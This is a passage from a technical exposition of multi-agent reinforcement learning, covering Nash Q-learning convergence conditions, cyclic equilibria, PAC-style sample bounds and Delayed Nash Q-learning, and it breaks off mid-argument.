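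Setting g = h and d = 0 in the same inequalities shows that each player's payoff is the same at all global optima of a game, and likewise at all its saddle points. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, this is how the conditions avoid the need to choose between equilibria.

Equal payoffs make the backup well defined, but the players may still fail to coordinate. If two players each get 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, each way of matching is a global optimum, and players who aim for different ones get 0. Saddle points in two-player games avoid this problem. If player 1 follows one saddle point and player 2 another, both still get their usual value, by the saddle-point inequalities.

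### Why the type must not change

The two conditions require more than that each stage game have a global optimum or a saddle point, as two symmetric games show. Each row gives a player's payoff for taking the first action listed when the other player takes the second.

| Own action, other's action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, C | 5 | 2 |
| D, D | 1 | 0.2 |

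In the first game, D is better whatever the other player does. Both playing D is a saddle point with value 1, because a player who stays with D would get 5 if the other deviated. In the second game, C is better whatever the other player does, and both playing C is a global optimum with value 3. Each game therefore has an equilibrium of one of the required types. No payoff in the second game is higher than the corresponding payoff in the first, yet the second game's equilibrium value is three times as large.

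A much smaller change is enough to break the contraction. If the payoffs for D are 3.01 against C and 0.51 against D, both playing D is a saddle point worth 0.51. If each of these payoffs is 0.02 lower, at 2.99 and 0.49, both playing C is a global optimum worth 3. The 0.02 change in the payoffs moves the value by 2.49. The jump in the game where only player 2 chooses has the same cause, since going left is a global optimum when x is negative and going right is a saddle point when x is positive.

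Suppose one game's payoffs are nowhere below another's. The inequalities above, with d = 0, show that the higher game's values are at least as high as the lower game's if the higher game's equilibrium is a global optimum or the lower game's is a saddle point. This order can fail only when the higher game uses a saddle point and the lower game a global optimum, as in the table. An algorithm that starts with high estimates and lowers them is therefore at risk if it encounters the saddle point before the global optimum.

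A single game can also have both types of equilibrium. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together is a global optimum worth 4. Both players hunting hares is a saddle point worth 3, because a player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The players must therefore agree on the type to use, which Albrecht and colleagues describe as an implicit additional requirement of the theorem.

### The objections of Bowling and Littman

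Hu and Wellman's 1998 proof includes a lemma stating that the backup is a contraction. Bowling found a counterexample to this lemma and examined how the stronger assumptions needed to repair it narrow the class of games that the theorem covers.

Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001) recast the method as two simpler algorithms, one for each condition. Shoham and colleagues give the updates for two players. Friend-Q backs up the player's own largest Q-value over all joint actions, while Foe-Q backs up the highest value the player can guarantee against any opponent.

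The maximum and maximin backups agree with the Nash backup whenever its conditions hold. At a global optimum, a player by definition gets the largest entry in its payoff table. At a saddle point, a player can guarantee its equilibrium payoff because the other player's deviations cannot reduce it. It cannot guarantee more because its equilibrium strategy is already a best reply to the other player's.

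This is a serious objection to Nash Q-learning as a method for general-sum games. Where the theorem applies, a player could compute the same backup without observing the other players' rewards, keeping tables for those players or solving for an equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues add that the conditions hold mainly in games that resemble common-reward and zero-sum games, for which convergent methods already existed. They also think a game's intermediate Q-values are extremely unlikely to all meet a condition, and that this is hard to check beforehand.

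The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The stage games in Hu and Wellman's experiments violated them, and learning still converged in many runs. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman nevertheless doubts that anyone can solve the general-sum problem in a meaningful way.

### When the Q-values are not enough

All the difficulties so far concern errors in the estimates. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) presents games in which even the correct Q-values are not enough to recover the equilibrium.

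One of their games has two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. "Keep" stays in the same state and "send" moves to the other one. The discount factor is γ = 0.75. The table shows this game and a second one, made by adding 0.25 to four of the rewards. Each pair lists player 1 first.

| State and action | Rewards, first game | Rewards, second game | Equilibrium Q-values, both games |
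|---|---|---|---|
| 1, keep | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| 1, send | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2, keep | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| 2, send | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

No pair of fixed actions is a stationary equilibrium of the first game, because player 2 prefers to match player 1's choice to send or keep, while player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In the second game, both send with probability 1/2.

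The equilibrium Q-values of the two games are nevertheless identical. In state 1, player 1 gets 4 from either action, as it must if it is willing to randomise, so its Q-values don't determine how often it should send. The right frequency keeps player 2 indifferent in state 2, and it depends on the rewards, which someone who sees only the Q-values doesn't know. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this kind there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium and different state values. They suggest that an algorithm might avoid the problem by storing state values as well. In the first game, state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2, which is two-thirds of the way from 4 to 6, so the probability of sending can be worked out from the state value.

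Hu and Wellman's conditions fail here too. In the stage game at state 1, sending is a global optimum and keeping is a saddle point, but sending two-thirds of the time is neither.

Zinkevich and colleagues also show that value iteration, which applies the exact backup to all states again and again, doesn't converge to the equilibrium values of the first game if it starts from zero. This is true for every rule that selects a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the stage game. The policies instead settle into a cycle of five steps, shown here in the order in which the players would carry them out:

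| Step | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Value of state 1 to player 1 | Value of state 2 to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 3 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 4 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 5 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |

In the stationary equilibrium, both of these values are 4. Value iteration uses the true rewards and transitions, so more data would not help.

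The Friend and Foe backups converge in this game, because both are always contractions, but the resulting policies are not equilibria. Under the Friend backup, both players always send, and player 1 gets 0 but could get 4 by keeping. Under the Foe backup, both always keep, and player 1 gets 4 but could get 9 by sending.

The five-step cycle, by contrast, is an equilibrium. If the players share a clock and repeat the five steps, neither gains by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. A standard Nash Q-learner cannot represent it because its table has only one entry for each state and joint action, regardless of the time step.

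Such cycles are not rare. Zinkevich and colleagues generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in up to about a tenth of the games in a batch. About half of these failures were in games with no stationary equilibrium in fixed actions; in the rest, one existed but value iteration didn't find it. In 26% of games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight backup rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. One rule, which picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

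### Continuity instead of the two conditions

In October 2026, Adalat and colleagues proved that Nash Q-learning converges in finite-horizon games without either of Hu and Wellman's conditions.

The theorem starts from a selector, a fixed rule that picks one Nash equilibrium for every state and every possible stage game. Applying this rule backwards in time through the true game gives one true stage game for each state and time. The main assumption is that the selected equilibrium's payoffs are continuous at each of these true stage games, so small enough estimation errors cause only small errors in the selected payoffs. This holds if the selected policies vary continuously there, or if each player's payoff is the same in all equilibria of the true stage game.

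The theorem also needs the usual conditions on learning rates, including enough updates of every entry that matters. The Q-values then converge with probability 1 to those of the selected equilibrium, and the exploitability of the learned policies goes to zero. The proof works backwards in time:

1. When the episode ends, the players' payoffs are known exactly.
2. Suppose that the values one step later have converged. The average target for an earlier entry then has an error that shrinks to zero, and the learning rates average out the noise, so the entry converges too.
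3. Once the entries of a stage game have converged, continuity makes the payoffs of its selected equilibrium converge. These are the state's values, and the argument moves back another step.

The proof does not use a contraction, and the estimated games that arise during learning need not have a global optimum or a saddle point. The game with rows top and bottom meets the continuity assumption because the true game has only one equilibrium. The game where only player 2 chooses fails the assumption when x is exactly 0, no matter which selector is used. The theorem covers games with rewards only at the end of an episode, but the same argument works for rewards along the way.

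Adalat and colleagues also tested Nash Q-learning with a selector that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Training finished only on the stag hunt, where the players learned to coordinate in all five runs. On the other seven tasks, training did not finish within the 96-hour time limit.

Like Hu and Wellman's theorem, this one is asymptotic. Continuity guarantees that small enough errors are harmless, but it doesn't give the threshold, which depends on the game. In the next-to-last period of the undiscounted game between the two firms, for example, a firm that cuts alone gets only 0.02 less than if both hold. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, both holding remains an equilibrium. With slightly larger errors it may stop being one, and the value can drop from 1.27 to about 0.73. The players don't know the gap beforehand, and the number of samples needed to resolve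 it grows with its inverse square. Since the gap can be arbitrarily small, continuity alone gives no bound in terms of the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, ε and δ.

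## Three conditions that give a bound

The convergence theorems describe behavior in the limit but don't bound the number of steps. To get a bound, researchers usually adapt an argument first developed for a single learner. The learner overestimates the value of whatever it has little data on and acts on those estimates. It then either earns about as much as it estimated, which is at least close to the optimum, or encounters something it has little data on and learns from it. Because the amount to learn is limited, the learner can do badly only a limited number of times.

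### Do well or learn something

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, used this argument to bound learning in general Markov decision processes without letting the learner reset to a starting state. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities well. It then plans in a model that keeps the known states and replaces all the others with a single state, where the learner stays forever and earns nothing.

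Starting from a known state, the best policy for the next T steps gets some of its expected return from paths that stay among the known states and the rest from paths that leave. If the paths that leave contribute less than α, the learner can find a nearly optimal policy by planning in the reduced model. Otherwise they contribute at least α, and since no path returns more than some maximum G, the best policy must leave with probability at least α/G. The learner can then plan for a policy that is at least as likely to leave. For example, if the optimum is 8, the paths that stay contribute 7.5 and G is 10, the best policy leaves with probability at least 0.5/10 = 0.05.

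If there are N states and each becomes known after m visits, the learner can visit unknown states at most Nm times. Each attempt to reach an unknown state succeeds with probability at least α/G, so about NmG/α attempts are enough, ignoring logarithmic terms.

E3 has to choose between exploring and exploiting each time it plans. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max avoids this choice by assigning the extra state the maximum reward, Rmax, instead of zero. If an opponent keeps the agent away from unknown joint actions, play stays where the agent's model is accurate, and the agent earns the reward its plan predicted. Over the next T steps, either the agent's expected average reward is within α of the best it could guarantee, or it plays an unknown joint action with probability at least α/Rmax.

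*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) changed the payoff again, setting it for each unknown state-action pair to the learner's current estimate of that pair's value. This altered process appears only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need a model. The theorem covers both R-max and Delayed Q-learning, which keeps only a table of Q-values. Zehfroosh and Tanner extended it to two-player games.

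### The known set and the auxiliary game

Their theorem concerns discounted games with rewards between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds v_max = 1/(1 − γ). It applies to Nash-greedy algorithms, in which the players always follow an equilibrium of the stage game that their current estimates define. The players never choose actions at random just to explore, so any exploration has to come from estimates that are too high.

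At each step, the proof divides the pairs of state and joint action into a known set K and the rest. An escape event is a step at which the players play a pair outside K. The theorem allows any division that depends only on the play so far. A useful choice is to call a pair known if its estimate is not much higher than its true expected reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows. The players don't know the true game, so they cannot check whether a pair is known, but the algorithm does not require this check.

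The auxiliary game has the same rewards and transitions as the true game for every known pair. Once the players play an unknown pair (s, a), player i receives (1 − γ)Qᵢ(s, a) at that step and at every later step, whatever anyone does. The total is

(1 − γ)Qᵢ(s, a) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = Qᵢ(s, a),

so an unknown pair is worth exactly its current estimate.

Suppose the two firms from the first section start with every estimate at 10, the maximum for γ = 0.9. They have plenty of data on weak markets, but in a strong market they have only held so far. Their estimates might then be 8.55 for a weak market, 9.67 for both holding in a strong one, and still 10 for the other three joint actions there. Both holding in a strong market is a known pair because its estimate is consistent with the estimates of what follows: 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8.55) = 9.67. However, that estimate is well above the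 true value of 7.16.

In every equilibrium of this stage game, at least one firm cuts with probability 1, so an escape event occurs in the next strong market. After that event, each firm would earn 1 per period forever in the auxiliary game. In the true game, no firm ever earns more than 0.9 in a period, and the estimates will eventually fall as data accumulate. When the estimated value of a strong market falls, the estimate of 9.67 for both firms holding becomes too high, and that pair can drop out of the known set until its estimate also falls.

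### The theorem

Let v̂ᵢ(s) be player i's current estimate of the value of state s, which is its payoff in the chosen equilibrium of the stage game. Let πₜ be the policies that these equilibria prescribe at step t, and let vᵢᴷ(s, πₜ) be what player i would earn in the auxiliary game if the players followed πₜ forever. The theorem requires three conditions to hold together, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every player, state and step:

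- optimism: v̂ᵢ(s) ≥ vᵢ(s, π*) − ε;
- accuracy: v̂ᵢ(s) ≤ vᵢᴷ(s, πₜ) + ε;
- bounded complexity: the number of steps with an update to any estimate, plus the number of escape events, is at most ζ.

It also assumes that no estimate exceeds v_max and that K changes only when there is an update or an escape event. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every player's value is at least its Nash value minus 4ε at all but

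O( ζ/(ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps. The theorem dates from 2020, and Zehfroosh and Tanner published a journal version in 2023.

### The proof, line by line

Fix a step t, and let

H = ln(1/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ).

As the second section showed, rewards more than H steps away are worth at most ε in total. Let p be the probability that an update or an escape event occurs within the next H steps. A value written with "; H" counts only the rewards from the next H steps.

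1. Drop all rewards after H steps. Rewards are never negative, so this can only lower the players' true value: vᵢ(sₜ, 𝒜ₜ) ≥ vᵢ(sₜ, 𝒜ₜ; H).
2. Replace the true game with the auxiliary game. The players keep following πₜ until an update, and the two games have the same rewards and transitions until an escape event. Play therefore differs only if one of these events occurs, and the difference then costs at most 2v_max: vᵢ(sₜ, 𝒜ₜ; H) ≥ vᵢᴷ(sₜ, πₜ; H) − 2v_max p.
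3. Put the later rewards back, this time in the auxiliary game. They are worth at most ε, so vᵢᴷ(sₜ, πₜ; H) ≥ vᵢᴷ(sₜ, πₜ) − ε.
4. By accuracy, vᵢᴷ(sₜ, πₜ) ≥ v̂ᵢ(sₜ) − ε.
5. By optimism, v̂ᵢ(sₜ) ≥ vᵢ(sₜ, π*) − ε.

Together, these inequalities give

vᵢ(sₜ, 𝒜ₜ) ≥ vᵢ(sₜ, π*) − 3ε − 2v_max p.

The factor of 2 in the last term comes from the single-agent proof. Strehl and colleagues let v_max be any upper bound on values, including one tighter than 1/(1 − γ). The return along a path through their altered process can then include up to v_max from known pairs and up to v_max more from an unknown one. With v_max = 1/(1 − γ), no reward in the auxiliary game exceeds 1, so the loss could be bounded by v_max without the factor of 2.

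The rest of the proof depends on the size of p. If p is below ε/(2v_max), the last term is less than ε, and each player gets at least their Nash value minus 4ε. Some pairs can still be unknown at this point, as long as the players are unlikely to reach them soon. The players may therefore do well forever without learning the whole game.

If p is at least ε/(2v_max) = ε(1 − γ)/2, the players may do badly, but an update or escape event has at least this probability of occurring within the next H steps. The first block of H steps starts at the earliest step where p is this large, and each later block starts at the first such step after the previous block ends. Each block counts as a coin toss that lands heads if an event occurs. The tosses are not independent, but each has at least this probability of heads whatever happened before, which is enough for the counting argument.

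If a coin lands heads with probability q, then O((k/q) ln(1/δ)) tosses give at least k heads with probability at least 1 − δ. The third condition allows at most ζ heads, so the number of tosses is at most of order ζ/(ε(1 − γ)) × ln(1/δ). Each block contains at most H bad steps, so multiplying by H gives the bound in the theorem. The conditions and the coin bound can each fail with probability at most δ, so the total failure probability is at most 2δ.

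For example, suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 1,000. Then H is 47 steps, and a toss lands heads with probability at least 0.005. By a standard Chernoff bound, (2/q)(k + ln(1/δ)) tosses are enough for k heads. About 400,000 blocks, or 19 million steps, are therefore enough for a guarantee of 4ε = 0.4. A guarantee of 0.1 requires ε = 0.025, which raises the count to about 96 million steps even if ζ stays the same. In practice, ζ also grows as ε shrinks.

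One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the length of a block and the other from v_max, the loss an event can cause. Neither depends on the number of players. The single-agent theorem multiplies ζ by the same factors, so joint actions must raise the bound through ζ.

The two single-agent algorithms also differ only in ζ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Strehl and colleagues obtain S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps for R-max and SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) for Delayed Q-learning, where A is the single agent's number of actions. Dividing both by the common factor 1/(ε(1 − γ)²) gives a ζ of order S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) for R-max and SA/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for Delayed Q-learning. R-max needs an accurate estimate of every transition probability, which adds a factor of S. Delayed Q-learning needs only accurate Q-values, but its bound grows faster as ε shrinks.

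### What fails without each condition

Optimism connects the players' expected values to π*, the equilibrium in the guarantee. Suppose the two firms' tables already contain the exact Q-values for always cutting, and every pair is known. The auxiliary game is then the true game, so accuracy holds. No estimate needs to change, so ζ can be 0. But the firms will cut forever and earn only 3.21 in a strong market. If π* is the cutting equilibrium, optimism holds and the theorem correctly implies that there are no bad steps. If π* is the holding equilibrium, optimism fails, and the other two conditions would not make the firms look for something better.

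High initial estimates would prevent this problem for a single learner but may not in a game, because a Nash backup can produce a value that is too low even when every entry is too high. Zehfroosh and Tanner's general theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so each algorithm needs its own proof of optimism.

The condition allows estimates to fall short by ε. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) also uses estimates that need not be fully optimistic. Its algorithm for a single learner adds a bonus proportional to 1/n after n visits to a state and action. Lee and Oh prove a sharper regret bound than earlier methods had, but their result does not cover games.

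The accuracy condition rules out unfounded optimism. If the firms set every estimate to 10 and never changed them, optimism would always hold. If every pair also counted as known, there would be no updates or escape events. But every joint action would be an equilibrium of the estimated stage game, so the firms might cut forever, expecting 10 and earning 3.21. The condition limits only overestimates, so it still holds if the players would earn more in the auxiliary game than they expect.

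Calling every pair unknown satisfies the accuracy condition, because the auxiliary game's payoffs then exactly equal the estimates. But every step is then an escape event, so no finite ζ exists. The choice of K therefore involves a trade-off. K must exclude pairs whose estimates are much too high, but the players must not keep playing the pairs it excludes.

Ordinary Nash Q-learning does not meet the condition that limits the number of updates. With a learning rate of 1/k at the k-th visit, it can keep changing an entry at every step by smaller and smaller amounts, so the number of updates has no limit. An algorithm can meet the condition by collecting a batch of data before each change and skipping changes that would be too small, as Delayed Nash Q-learning does.

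The chain of inequalities does not use the fact that πₜ or π* is an equilibrium. The same proof would work for any rule that assigns policies and values to a stage game, and for any benchmark π*, as long as the three conditions held. The theorem can therefore guarantee payoffs, but not that players have no profitable deviations. The inequalities also apply to each player separately, so the argument extends unchanged to more than two players.

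### Where the players must choose the same equilibrium

The definition of v̂ᵢ(s) and the accuracy condition both assume that the players follow the same equilibrium. The accuracy condition compares v̂ᵢ(s) with the value of the policies they actually use. When the players in the previous section's stag hunt computed different equilibria, one hunted the stag alone and got 0. This could happen at every step even if both players had the correct tables and every pair were known. The lone hunter's estimate would be optimistic, and more data would not help. Only the accuracy condition would fail, with an error equal to everything that player expected to earn.

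Zehfroosh and Tanner rely on the players having identical tables but give no rule for choosing between equilibria. One remedy is for both players to run the same deterministic solver on their tables. If the equilibrium is mixed, they can still draw their actions separately, because v̂ᵢ(s) already assumes independent draws. But the tables must be identical. If one player missed a single reward, the solver could return different equilibria to the two players near a tie. Different choices are harmless if the players use saddle points in a two-player game, as the previous section showed.

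Because the players need a shared rule, the theorem is a realistic account of learning only in some settings. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews update rules for stochastic games and finds that most require coordination and heavy computation. It describes these rules more as ways to compute an equilibrium than as something self-interested players would naturally do. That description fits the three-condition theorem well. A designer who controls both players can give them the same solver, but two rival firms would first have to agree on which equilibrium to compute.

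## Delayed Nash Q-learning and its step count

Zehfroosh and Tanner designed Delayed Nash Q-learning to meet the three conditions. The players visit a pair of state and joint action m times before they consider changing its estimate, and they make the change only if the estimate would fall by enough. With two players, S states and A joint actions, the number of bad steps is at most of order

SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸),

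ignoring logarithms. A bad step is one at which some player's value is more than 4ε below its Nash value. The proof needs a stricter condition on the stage games than the one in the 2020 paper. Under a stricter condition, the same lemmas also limit exploitability, which the paper does not consider.

### The algorithm

The players fix the batch size m and a small amount ε₁ in advance. Every estimate starts at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. Both players run the same algorithm and keep identical tables.

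1. In state s, the players follow an equilibrium of the stage game that their current estimates define. They observe the joint action a, the rewards r₁ and r₂, and the next state s′.
2. If a batch for (s, a) is in progress, they add the target rᵢ + γv̂ᵢ(s′) to a running total for each player i. Here v̂ᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in the chosen equilibrium at s′.
3. After m targets, they compute the average for each player. If Qᵢ(s, a) exceeds player i's average by at least 2ε₁, they replace it with the average plus ε₁. Otherwise they leave it alone.
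4. They start another batch for (s, a) only if some estimate, anywhere in the tables, has changed since the previous batch for (s, a) began. A flag for each pair records whether this is the case.

Suppose the two firms from the first section use γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.01. The first m times both firms hold in a strong market, every target is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 if both markets' values are still 10. The average is 0.2 below the starting estimate of 10, so the estimate falls to 9.81. Much later, the estimate for both firms cutting might be 3.400 and the average of a new batch 3.385. The difference is less than 0.02, so the estimate doesn't change. If no other estimate has changed since that batch began, the firms stop collecting data on the pair until another estimate changes.

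The added ε₁ allows for sampling error. It keeps the new estimate too high rather than too low, even if the batch somewhat underestimated the true value.

The proof needs the flag because it limits the number of attempts to change an estimate. Each attempt has a small chance of using an unrepresentative batch, so if the players kept making attempts forever, some batch would eventually be unrepresentative, however large m was. With a limit on the number of attempts, m can be large enough to make all of them reliable.

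### The single-agent original

The algorithm adapts delayed Q-learning, a single-learner method that Strehl, Li and three colleagues introduced in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2006). Delayed Q-learning was the first method to have a PAC bound while storing only values and no model of the transitions. Its bound also settled an open question by showing that learning to act well takes less data than estimating every transition probability.

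Strehl and Li note that m ordinary Q-learning updates with a suitably shrinking learning rate produce much the same result as one delayed update, but without the ε₁ that the delayed update adds. The delayed learner keeps its estimate fixed while it collects data, which averages out some of the noise.

The version for games replaces the maximum at the next state with an equilibrium payoff and keeps a table for each player. The counts in the proof change accordingly. With κ = SA/((1 − γ)ε₁), where A is the number of joint actions in the game and of single actions otherwise, they are:

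| At most | One learner | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| Successful updates | κ | 2κ |
| Attempted updates | SA(1 + κ) | 2SA(1 + 2κ) |
| Escape events | 2mκ | 4mκ |

Strehl and colleagues let a single learner start from any known upper bounds U(s, a) instead of 1/(1 − γ), but this refinement does not carry over to delayed Nash Q-learning. Their step count then scales with the total amount by which these bounds exceed the optimal values of their states, because a single learner never again picks an action whose estimate has dropped below the optimal value of the state. Players in a mixed equilibrium do pick such actions. In matching pennies, for example, each joint action is worth less to the losing player than the value of the game, yet both players keep playing all four joint actions.

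### Counting the updates

A successful update lowers an entry by at least ε₁, since the old estimate was at least 2ε₁ above the average and the new one is ε₁ above it. The entry starts at 1/(1 − γ) and cannot fall below zero, because rewards are never negative. It can therefore change at most 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) times. With SA pairs and two players, there are at most 2κ successful updates in total.

This also limits how often the players must compute an equilibrium. The stage game in a state changes only when an entry for that state changes, so the players can store each equilibrium and solve for a new one at most 2κ times after the start. In ordinary Nash Q-learning, they may have to solve for a new one after every step.

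For attempted updates, the rule in step 4 does the work. Apart from the first batch, each batch for a pair needs a change somewhere in the tables after the previous batch began and before the new one does. These intervals don't overlap, so no change can justify two batches for the same pair. Each pair therefore has at most 1 + 2κ batches, and each batch leads to an attempt on two entries, which gives 2SA(1 + 2κ) attempts. (Zehfroosh and Tanner's proof places the change between the two attempts. It may in fact come earlier, during the first of the two batches, but the count is the same.)

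### Choosing the batch size

Each target lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent targets falls short of its expected value by ε₁ or more with probability at most

exp(−2mε₁²(1 − γ)²).

The same limit applies to an average that is too high. The players can afford a total failure probability of δ/3 for each type of error, spread over at most 2SA(1 + 2κ) attempts, so each attempt may fail with probability δ/(6SA(1 + 2κ)). Solving for m gives

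m = ln(6SA(1 + 2κ)/δ) / (2ε₁²(1 − γ)²).

The numbers of states and actions affect m only through the logarithm, because each batch is used to estimate one average rather than a whole distribution over next states.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but the players choose where to go next based on what they have already seen. Strehl and colleagues handle this by fixing a pair and a possible sequence of m outcomes. Whenever the pair comes up, its reward and next state do not depend on the past, so the chance that the learner visits the pair m times and sees exactly that sequence is at most the chance of drawing it in m independent trials.

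### Optimism by induction

The proof of optimism shows that no entry ever falls below its true Nash Q-value. This is true at the start, when every entry has the highest possible value. Suppose it has been true so far, and that the values v̂ᵢ have also stayed at or above the Nash values. An entry for (s, a) then changes after a batch with rewards r[1], …, r[m] and next states s[1], …, s[m]. Its new value is

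(1/m) Σ (r[j] + γv̂ᵢ(s[j])) + ε₁,

where each v̂ᵢ is the value at the time of that visit. Replacing these values with the Nash values can only lower the sum. The Nash values don't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the average is more than Qᵢ*(s, a) − ε₁. Adding ε₁ brings the new entry to at least Qᵢ*(s, a).

The proof would end here for one learner, but in a game it must also use the bound on the entries to bound the equilibrium payoffs. The inequalities from the third section prove this step if the equilibria of the estimated and true stage games are both global optima or both saddle points.

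The same inequalities show that values never rise, because successful updates only lower entries. The rest of the proof relies on this repeatedly.

### Counting the escape events

Zehfroosh and Tanner call a pair known if, for both players,

Qᵢ(s, a) − ( rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v̂ᵢ(s′) ) ≤ 3ε₁.

The expression in the large brackets is the entry's one-step backup, the value the entry would have if it were consistent with the current values of the next states. An unknown pair has, for at least one player, an entry more than 3ε₁ above its backup.

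Suppose a new batch begins for such an entry of player i. The expected target is then more than 3ε₁ below the entry, and it cannot rise during the batch because values can only fall. Sampling error adds less than ε₁, so the batch average is more than 2ε₁ below the entry and the update succeeds.

A pair can also become unknown partway through a batch, when the value of some next state falls. The update at the end of that batch may fail, because the early targets used the old, higher values. But an estimate has changed since the batch began, so the players may start another batch. The pair is still unknown, since falling values only widen the gap between the entry and its backup, so the second update succeeds.

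If a pair becomes unknown when no batch is in progress, the change that made it unknown also allows a new batch, which starts at the next visit. In every case, one of an unknown pair's entries falls within 2m visits. Each entry can fall at most 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) times, so the players visit unknown pairs at most 4mκ times in total.

### Accuracy and the final product

Accuracy compares v̂ᵢ with what player i would earn in the auxiliary game, where an unknown pair pays exactly its current estimate. Let Δ be the largest difference over all states. An unknown pair contributes nothing to it. For a known pair, the entry is at most 3ε₁ above its backup, and the backup differs from the pair's value in the auxiliary game by at most γΔ. Therefore

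Δ ≤ γΔ + 3ε₁, which gives Δ ≤ 3ε₁/(1 − γ).

The condition allows a difference of ε, so the players set ε₁ = (1 − γ)ε/3. This small threshold increases the number of steps needed, because ε₁ appears in both κ and m.

The number of updates and escape events is at most ζ = 2κ + 4mκ. Substituting for ε₁ gives a κ of order SA/(ε(1 − γ)²) and an m of order 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), so ζ is of order SA/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). The three-condition theorem then multiplies ζ by 1/(ε(1 − γ)²). The powers add up as follows:

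| Source | Power of 1/ε | Power of 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Height from which each entry starts | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest drop in an entry, ε₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Precision of each batch, ε₁ squared | 2 | 2 |
| Range of the targets, squared | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of an event in each block of steps | 1 | 1 |
| Length of a block | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

The method wastes data because an entry may fall many times, and each fall needs a fresh batch of m visits. Strehl and colleagues describe a batch as a sparse model that the learner uses once and throws away. R-max keeps the data for each pair, which is one reason its bound grows only as 1/ε³.

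Later bounds for single learners have much smaller exponents. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (2025) compares delayed Q-learning with variance-reduced Q-learning, which needs about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples from a simulator. The ratio of the second bound to the first is ε²(1 − γ)⁵, or one ten-millionth for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The paper attributes the improvement to the simulator, whose samples don't depend on earlier play. The second bound also counts samples towards a different goal, an accurate table, so the ratio overstates how much a better algorithm could reduce the sample count in online play.

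### When the equilibrium changes type

Zehfroosh and Tanner's 2020 paper assumes that every stage game the players meet has a global optimum or a saddle point, and adds that the algorithm "may use either of the two for its updates". The paper proves that values stay optimistic and never rise when all the equilibria are global optima or when all are saddle points, but its proofs don't cover a change from one type to the other.

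The stag hunt shows what can go wrong. Take a game with one state and γ = 0, so that each Q-value is just a reward, and divide the earlier payoffs by 5. Let ε = 0.03 and ε₁ = 0.01. All estimates start at 1, so every joint action is an equilibrium and a global optimum. Suppose the players first try one player hunting the stag alone, then the other, and then both hunting hares. Each joint action is still a global optimum when its turn comes. The tables now read:

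| Player 1, player 2 | True rewards | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| stag, hare | 0, 0.6 | 0.01, 0.61 |
| hare, stag | 0.6, 0 | 0.61, 0.01 |
| hare, hare | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.61, 0.61 |

Hunting the stag together is a global optimum, and hunting hares is a saddle point. The assumption allows the players to use the saddle point, and if they do, they hunt hares forever and never learn what hunting the stag together is worth. Each player then earns 0.6 per step, which is 0.2 less than in the stag equilibrium and outside the theorem's tolerance of 4ε = 0.12. The theorem as stated in 2020 therefore fails if π* is the stag equilibrium, although it holds if it is the hare equilibrium.

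Accuracy still holds in this example, since the players expect 0.61 and get 0.6, and there are no further updates or escape events. Only optimism fails, because 0.61 is too far below 0.8. If the players later switched to the global optimum, the estimated value would jump from 0.61 to 1 without an update, so the lemma that values never rise would fail too.

A rule that always prefers a global optimum avoids the trap in the stag hunt. But the assumption also allows a stage game to start with only a saddle point and gain a global optimum as some of its entries fall. The proofs don't cover that case either.

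Bowling repaired the original convergence proof for Nash Q-learning by requiring the same type of equilibrium in the true game and every estimate. That requirement also makes Zehfroosh and Tanner's lemmas valid, but it is stricter than they need. In Bowling's counterexample, the estimate has a global optimum and the true game has a saddle point, which makes the estimated value too high. This breaks a contraction but does not harm an algorithm that relies on high estimates. The harmful case is the reverse, where the estimate has a saddle point and the true game has a better global optimum, which makes the estimated value too low.

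The inequalities from the third section therefore support a weaker condition, which applies to each state separately:

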